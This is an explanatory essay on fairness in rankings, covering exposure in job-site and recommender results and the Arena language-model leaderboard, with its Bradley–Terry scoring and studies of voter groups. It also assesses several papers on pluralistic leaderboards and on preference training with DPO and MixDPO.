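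Estimates of exposure also depend on the assumed attention curve. In some tests, Biega and colleagues assumed that attention halves at each position and stops after the fifth. Under that curve, the women in the six-person example would get 89% less exposure than the men, compared with 45% less under the logarithmic curve. A site can estimate the real curve by experimenting with the order of its results.

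If men and women occupy every position equally often, as in the last row of the earlier table, their exposure is equal however quickly attention falls with position, so such a policy does not need an accurate attention curve. Exposure may still be unequal if something other than position attracts attention. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that items that stand out visually get more attention than their position would predict. On a job site, a badge or an unusual photo might have this effect.

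### When the fairness measure is faulty

Measures of fairness in rankings can be as misleading as the metrics they are meant to correct. LinkedIn's second measure, for instance, compares the gender mix with the target after every position and averages the differences, giving more weight to the top. Geyik and colleagues note that it gives the same score whether men or women are under-represented. They also say that a score of 0 means a perfect match at every position, but a list with a target of half women cannot score 0, because its first position holds only one person. For the six applicants, the best possible score is 0.22, for alternating lists, and the worst is 0.47, for lists that put all of one gender first (also new calculations). Someone who assumed the scale ran from 0 to 1 would think the worst list was about average.

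*The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in measures for recommender systems, which may rank films, products or job adverts. Some other measures give almost any ranking a score close to perfect fairness. Rampisela and colleagues have rescaled several measures so that 0 is the fairest score a system can achieve and 1 the least fair. They advise anyone designing a measure to check which inputs produce its best and worst scores, how it responds to changes, and whether any input makes it impossible to calculate.

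*Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Rampisela's doctoral thesis, explains how such failures happen. One measure, like that of Biega and colleagues, compares each item's relevance with the attention it gets, but it treats attention as falling linearly with position. In a list of k items, the item at position z gets a weight of (k − z)/(k − 1). If the list has only one item, as on some phone screens, the formula divides by zero and gives no score. In a list of two, the second item gets a weight of zero, meaning no attention at all. Changing the formula to (k + 1 − z)/k fixes both faults and gives the two items weights of 1 and 0.5.

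Another measure in the thesis does not depend on how many items the system shows. In an example with three items, of which the second and third are relevant, the score is 0.033 whether users see one, two or all three. The corrected measure gives 0 when users see only the first item, because both relevant items are equally hidden, and 0.158 when they see the first two, because only one relevant item is visible.

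Missing information is harder to fix. In one of the thesis's examples, the straight-line measure gives a fairly good score of 0.2 if unrated items count as irrelevant, and a poor score of 0.8 if they count as relevant. Job sites have the same problem because they rarely know whether candidates recruiters never contacted would have been suitable.

Whether a ranking is judged fair may depend on the measure used. Schumacher, Sikdar and Lutz (2022), in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, checked 11 measures of fairness between groups against 13 desirable properties and found that most had only a few. *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems* (2023) found that several measures of fairness between individual items gave conflicting results.

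## Language-model leaderboards and the average voter

Arena, a website called LMArena until January 2026, ranks language models using its users' votes. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. According to Arena, the site has more than 10 million monthly users and has collected over 82 million votes.

If voters disagree about what makes a good answer, a large minority may dislike every model at the top of a single ranking. Two papers from 2026 argue that Arena's ranking misrepresents its users in this way. Their theory is sound, but their evidence from Arena's votes is weaker than it looks. The clearest differences between groups appear in a separate study that recorded voters' ages.

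### How votes become a ranking

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a score. If models a and b have scores Rₐ and R_b, the chance that a wins a vote against b is

P(a beats b) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_b − Rₐ)/400)).

A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. Arena's software finds the scores under which the collected votes are most likely, then sorts the models by score. The formula also gives odds for pairs of models that voters have never compared. If model a leads model b by 100 points and b leads c by 100, a should beat c 76% of the time.

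Arena shows some pairs of models more often than others, so it reweights the votes to stop those pairs from dominating. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says that this keeps the scores unbiased however often each model appears. But the formula has no term for who is voting or what they asked, so the scores are an average over whoever voted.

That average represents some topics much better than others. Jung and colleagues compared the overall ranking with rankings for different kinds of prompt. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing and 0.70 for building web pages. None of the eight Claude models in the data was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing.

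Two of the topics that the overall ranking fits worst are programming topics, even though many of the prompts concern programming. A group can be over-represented among the voters and still be a minority, so the other voters can outvote it.

### When 40% of users dislike the top three

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, in which 60% of users rank them a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. In every pair, the model earlier in the alphabet wins 60% of the votes. If all pairs are equally common, a wins 60% of its votes overall, b 56%, c 52%, d 48%, e 44% and f 40%, and the Bradley–Terry ranking follows the same order.

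A user who tries the top three models on the leaderboard will try a, b and c. For the 40%, these are the three worst of the six, and their favourite is last on the leaderboard.

Arena cannot detect this problem from the votes alone. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population of ten equal groups with different tastes, in which every pair of models gets the same 60–40 result. Everyone's favourite in this population is a, b or c, so the same top three suits them all. To tell the two populations apart, Arena would need to know how the same person votes on several pairs.

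The paper uses local stability, a criterion from research on electing committees, to define when a ranking neglects a minority. A list of k models is locally stable if, for every model left off it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. A ranking is locally stable if its top k models meet this condition for every k.

With three models on the list, the limit is one-third. In the example, 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c, which is over the limit, so the ranking fails. The table compares this ranking with one that moves f up to second place.

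| Models on the list | Limit | Prefer f to all of them, order a, b, c, d, e, f | Prefer a missing model to all of them, order a, f, b, c, d, e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 40% | 0% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 40% | 0% |

The second ranking is stable at every length because each user's favourite model is in the top two. But 60% of users consider the second-place model the worst. A stable ranking is useful for choosing which models to try, but it doesn't reliably show which model most people would prefer.

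Local stability also offers little protection to small minorities. A group that makes up 5% of users can never exceed the limit on a list of 20 or fewer models, however much its members dislike everything on it. The criterion also depends only on the order of people's preferences, so someone who narrowly prefers a missing model counts as much as someone who finds the whole list useless.

### Building a more representative ranking

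Haghtalab and colleagues propose two ways to produce such rankings. Both choose models that represent many users well, set those users aside, and then choose models for the users who remain. One method adds one model at a time. The other chooses sets of one, two, four, eight and so on, and joins them into a ranking.

Only the method that joins sets has a proven guarantee for whole rankings, and that guarantee is too weak to help in practice. It allows the share of dissatisfied users to reach about 64/k, which is 64 times the limit. On a list of 64 or fewer models, every user could be dissatisfied and the guarantee would still hold. The case for the methods therefore rests on simulations.

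The main simulation used Arena's 20 highest-ranked models. The methods choose which pairs to show each user, so the researchers could not run them on votes that Arena had already collected, and simulated users instead. They calculated a Bradley–Terry ranking for each of the 20 largest prompt categories, then generated users whose preferences varied randomly around one of those rankings.

When users in each category agreed closely, the ordinary ranking broke the limit for lists of four and five models. With more variation among users, it broke the limit only for lists of five, and with a great deal of variation it never did. Both new methods always stayed within the limit.

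The paper's tables suggest a mundane cause. The simulation placed 30% of its users in the two categories where the March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro came first. The overall ranking put that preview sixth, so about 30% of users preferred it to every model in the top five, above the limit of 20%. But the finished version of Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, and it was the second choice of users in the larger of the two categories. The simulation shows that Arena's ranking can break the rule, but the users it leaves out seem to lose little.

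The new methods also require more comparisons from each user. In sample runs, the typical user compared 5 pairs under one method and 24 under the other. Each simulated user represented one category of prompt, whereas a real person may ask for both code and poems.

### Rankings by language

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed 89,193 decisive votes on 52 models, cast in 2025 with prompts in 116 languages. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, they conclude that the overall ranking is largely misleading because speakers of different languages want different things.

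When separate rankings were fitted to families of related languages, the overall top five models moved by 5 to 14 places on average from their overall ranks. Grok 4, third overall, came last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa. But it was released on 9 July 2025, near the end of the period the votes cover, so its rank in that family may depend on very few votes.

Some of the paper's most striking figures are unreliable or mean less than they seem to:

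- **Cancelled votes.** The abstract says that nearly two-thirds of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that someone else voted the opposite way on the same pair. The main text says 72.28%. Neither figure shows that there are groups with different tastes. If the better model in every pair won 64% of the votes, 36 votes on each side would cancel in every 100, or 72%, even if all the voters were alike.
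- **Near-random contests.** The paper says that a 50-point gap gives the higher model a 53% chance of winning. By the usual formula, which the paper itself gives, the chance is 57%. The lower figure comes from an appendix that replaces the 10 in the formula with e, about 2.718.
- **The top 50.** The 50-point gap is between the first and 50th models on Arena's website in May 2026. In the data that the paper analyses, the gap between first and 50th is 268 points, which gives the top model an 82% chance by the usual formula and 66% by the other.

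The main result concerns small collections of rankings, which Moondra and colleagues call portfolios. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gave the actual winner at least a certain chance of winning, apparently 65% for the headline figures. The single overall ranking covered 21% of votes. With a portfolio of five rankings, more than 96% of votes were covered by at least one of the five. The researchers infer that most users belong to one of five groups with similar preferences.

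This inference does not follow, because the test picks the best of the five rankings for each vote after the winner is known. If the five were random orderings of the models, with wide gaps between the scores, each would put the winner of a given vote ahead half the time, and all five would be wrong together on only 1 vote in 32. They would cover 97% of votes without containing any information about anyone's preferences. The paper's other example, which uses the COMPAS data on reoffending, has the same flaw. One portfolio has a false positive rate of zero, but only because the method assigns each defendant to whichever model came closest to the true outcome, which a court would not know in advance.

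Portfolios of models might be more useful than rankings, since a company could offer its customers a choice of several. Moondra and colleagues report that six well-chosen models cover about twice as many votes as the overall top six. They had to guess how each voter would have judged models they never saw. The estimates also look inconsistent, because Gemini 2.5 Pro alone covers 10.6% of votes in one list and 16.2% in another.

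### Small samples and the random baseline

According to the abstract, scores were about 100 times more spread out within single languages than in the overall ranking. Moondra and colleagues take this as a sign that people who share a language agree, but small samples could also explain it. They included groups with as few as 50 votes, which is fewer than two appearances on average for each of the 52 models. If a model wins both its votes, the Bradley–Terry method gives it the highest score the software allows.

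The overall scores span 277 points, so a spread 100 times as wide would imply odds of at least 10³⁰ to 1 that the top model beats the bottom one, which is stronger agreement than any group of people shows. In some groups, the votes did not connect all the models through comparisons. For Italian creative-writing prompts, voters had preferred model A to model B and model C to model D, and the method ranked all four even though nobody had compared A or B with C or D.

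As a check, the researchers also fitted rankings to random groups of votes, and the scores were much less spread out than those of the language groups. If the random groups were as small as the language groups, chance alone could not explain the difference. But the paper does not give their size, and larger groups would have less spread-out scores regardless of language. The researchers also tested each language's ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, which makes the rankings look more accurate than they are, especially for small groups. A fairer test would withhold some of each language's votes and check whether that language's ranking predicted them better than the overall ranking did.

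The paper found that, among languages with at least 100 votes, the overall ranking covered those with few votes about as well as those with many. This counts against the idea that the ranking neglects small languages.

Language is only a rough proxy for a group of people. Arena's data do not identify voters, so a few enthusiasts may have cast most of the votes in a small language. Many people whose first language is not English also write their prompts in English. A model may rank low in Arabic because it writes Arabic badly, rather than because Arabic speakers have unusual tastes. That would give Arabic speakers choosing a model an even stronger reason to want a separate ranking.

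### Voters of known age and background

Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, avoided some of these problems by recording who its voters were. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 models. Each person chose a topic, exchanged at least three messages with two models at once, and then said which was better.

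The researchers estimated one overall score for each model, plus adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics. They used partial pooling, which keeps an adjustment close to zero unless the votes give good evidence for a larger one. A group with few votes therefore cannot produce the extreme scores seen in the language rankings. Each of the 22 groups also contributed at least 1,848 comparisons. The researchers then weighted the adjustments to match the census.

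Rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, made by the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came first overall, was also the favourite of the oldest group in both countries.

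Many of the lower-ranked models had scores too close to separate, so some of the movement is probably due to chance. Weighting by the census makes the average more representative, but small groups still have little influence on it.

The choice of voters and topics may matter more than any of these differences. Magistral Medium was in the group just behind the top two in Prolific's study, but last of 52 models in the overall ranking that Moondra and colleagues calculated from Arena's votes. Prolific paid its participants, who asked most often about health, sport and technology, while Arena's users were volunteers who often asked about programming. The studies also differed in other ways, so it is unclear from this comparison what caused the difference in the model's rank.

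### Experts and crowd workers

Groups can disagree about many individual answers and still produce the same ranking. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined 10,461 comparisons between six models, each judged by two crowd workers and two screened experts. In 2,885 cases, the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but the experts and the crowd workers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these cases. The two sets of judgments still ranked the six models in the same order.

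The disagreements between crowd workers and experts mostly cancelled out. Switching from crowd workers to experts changed each model's share of wins by less than 3 percentage points and left the ranking the same. This was partly luck, because four of the five gaps between neighbouring models were also under 3 points, so changes that small could have reordered them. The ranking also stayed the same in a second data set, where the judges were a benchmark's authors and experts they had recruited.

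These results show that different judgments don't always change a ranking, but a change becomes more likely as more models are ranked. The two closest models were 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. With ten models spread evenly over the same range, Jha estimates an 86% chance that switching judges would move at least one of them, and with 20 models it would be almost certain. Arena ranks many more than 20. However, a swap between neighbours may not matter much. The experts are also not a minority with a shared taste, since the two of them disagreed on half of all the comparisons.

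Cancelling out does not help when a system uses the judgments one at a time. Jha tested three language models as automatic judges, and all three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 points. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site introduced AutoEvals in July 2026, which rank models using automated judges trained on its users' preferences. If those judges also favour the most common taste, their rankings will reflect it even though nobody votes in them.

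### Training on the average preference

A ranking has more influence if developers build models to rank higher on it. Arena lets them test several unreleased versions under anonymous labels and tells them the results privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities and institutes, argues that private testing and unequal access to data let some developers tailor their models to Arena. A developer who releases the highest-scoring version is choosing the one the average voter prefers.

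Developers also train models directly on people's choices between two answers. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises the average of

−log σ(β × Δr), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

Here Δr measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and β is a fixed number, often 0.1. The function σ is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. Groups that supply more examples have more influence, as in other standard training.

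This can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer X and 40% prefer answer Y, and the model initially gives each answer half the time. The average loss is lowest when σ(β × Δr) equals 0.6, which makes Δr about 4.05. The model is then 58 times as likely to give X as Y, so it gives X about 98% of the time.

In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in a small model trained with DPO on two collections of human preferences. They measured how much more probable the trained model made preferred answers than rejected ones, and averaged this margin by education level. The education groups with the fewest comparisons tended to have the smallest margins. The ordinary average hid this pattern, and a group-balanced average reflected it better. However, each test used only 425 comparisons, so the smallest groups' results must depend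 heavily on chance.

The alternative, MixDPO, replaces the fixed β with a range of values learned from the data. This allows some preferences to be stronger than others, without requiring information about who holds them. On PRISM, a dataset designed to include people with varied values, MixDPO raised both the ordinary average margin and the group-balanced one.

The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo compare each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo chose the trained model's answer. The two versions of MixDPO assume differently shaped distributions for β.

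| Preference data | Model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia 2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM | Llama 3.2 1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment | Pythia 2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment | Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH | Pythia 2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH | Llama 3.2 1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

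The log-normal version did at least as well as DPO every time, while the gamma version did much worse on Anthropic HH, which covers a narrower range of values. The paper's claim to help groups without lowering the average therefore holds better for the log-normal version.

A more basic limit of MixDPO is that it assumes people share one idea of quality and differ only in how strongly they respond to it. When 40% of people prefer Y, as in the earlier example, it will still favour X.

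A developer who knows which group each person belongs to could instead train for the least-satisfied group, as group DRO does in comment filters. In the example, the loss for the group that prefers X is lowest when Δr is large, and the other group's loss is lowest when Δr is far below zero. The higher of the two losses is smallest when Δr is zero, so the model would keep giving each answer half the time. In the minority, 50% of people would get the answer they want instead of 2%, but the share across everyone would fall from 60% to 50%. Imai and colleagues did not test such a method. The method would also give the most weight to a group whose recorded preferences were inconsistent, since no model can fit those well.

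A chatbot can avoid some of this conflict by giving different people different answers, as a film recommender does. Training for the average matters most when the model knows nothing about the person asking.

### What Arena publishes and what it removes

Arena now publishes separate leaderboards for text, web development, search, documents, images, video and agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Arena says it has also added categories for expert-level questions and for different occupations. A programmer or a lawyer can therefore look for a ranking closer to their own needs. The votes Arena has released include the language of each prompt, so anyone can also calculate a ranking for one language, though the small-sample problems described earlier still apply.

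These breakdowns group votes by what people asked, not by who they are, so they would not show whether older and younger people prefer different answers to the same question.

The overall score can still affect which models remain available to vote on. Arena's rules allow it to retire a model when several companies offer cheaper models that are "strictly better" according to the overall score. In the six-model example, f is the favourite of 40% of users but has the lowest score, so it would be the first candidate for retirement if the others were cheaper. Those users could then no longer vote for it, and new votes would not show that they had wanted it. Arena publishes a list of retired models, so researchers could check older votes to see whether any of these models were favourites for a particular language or kind of task.
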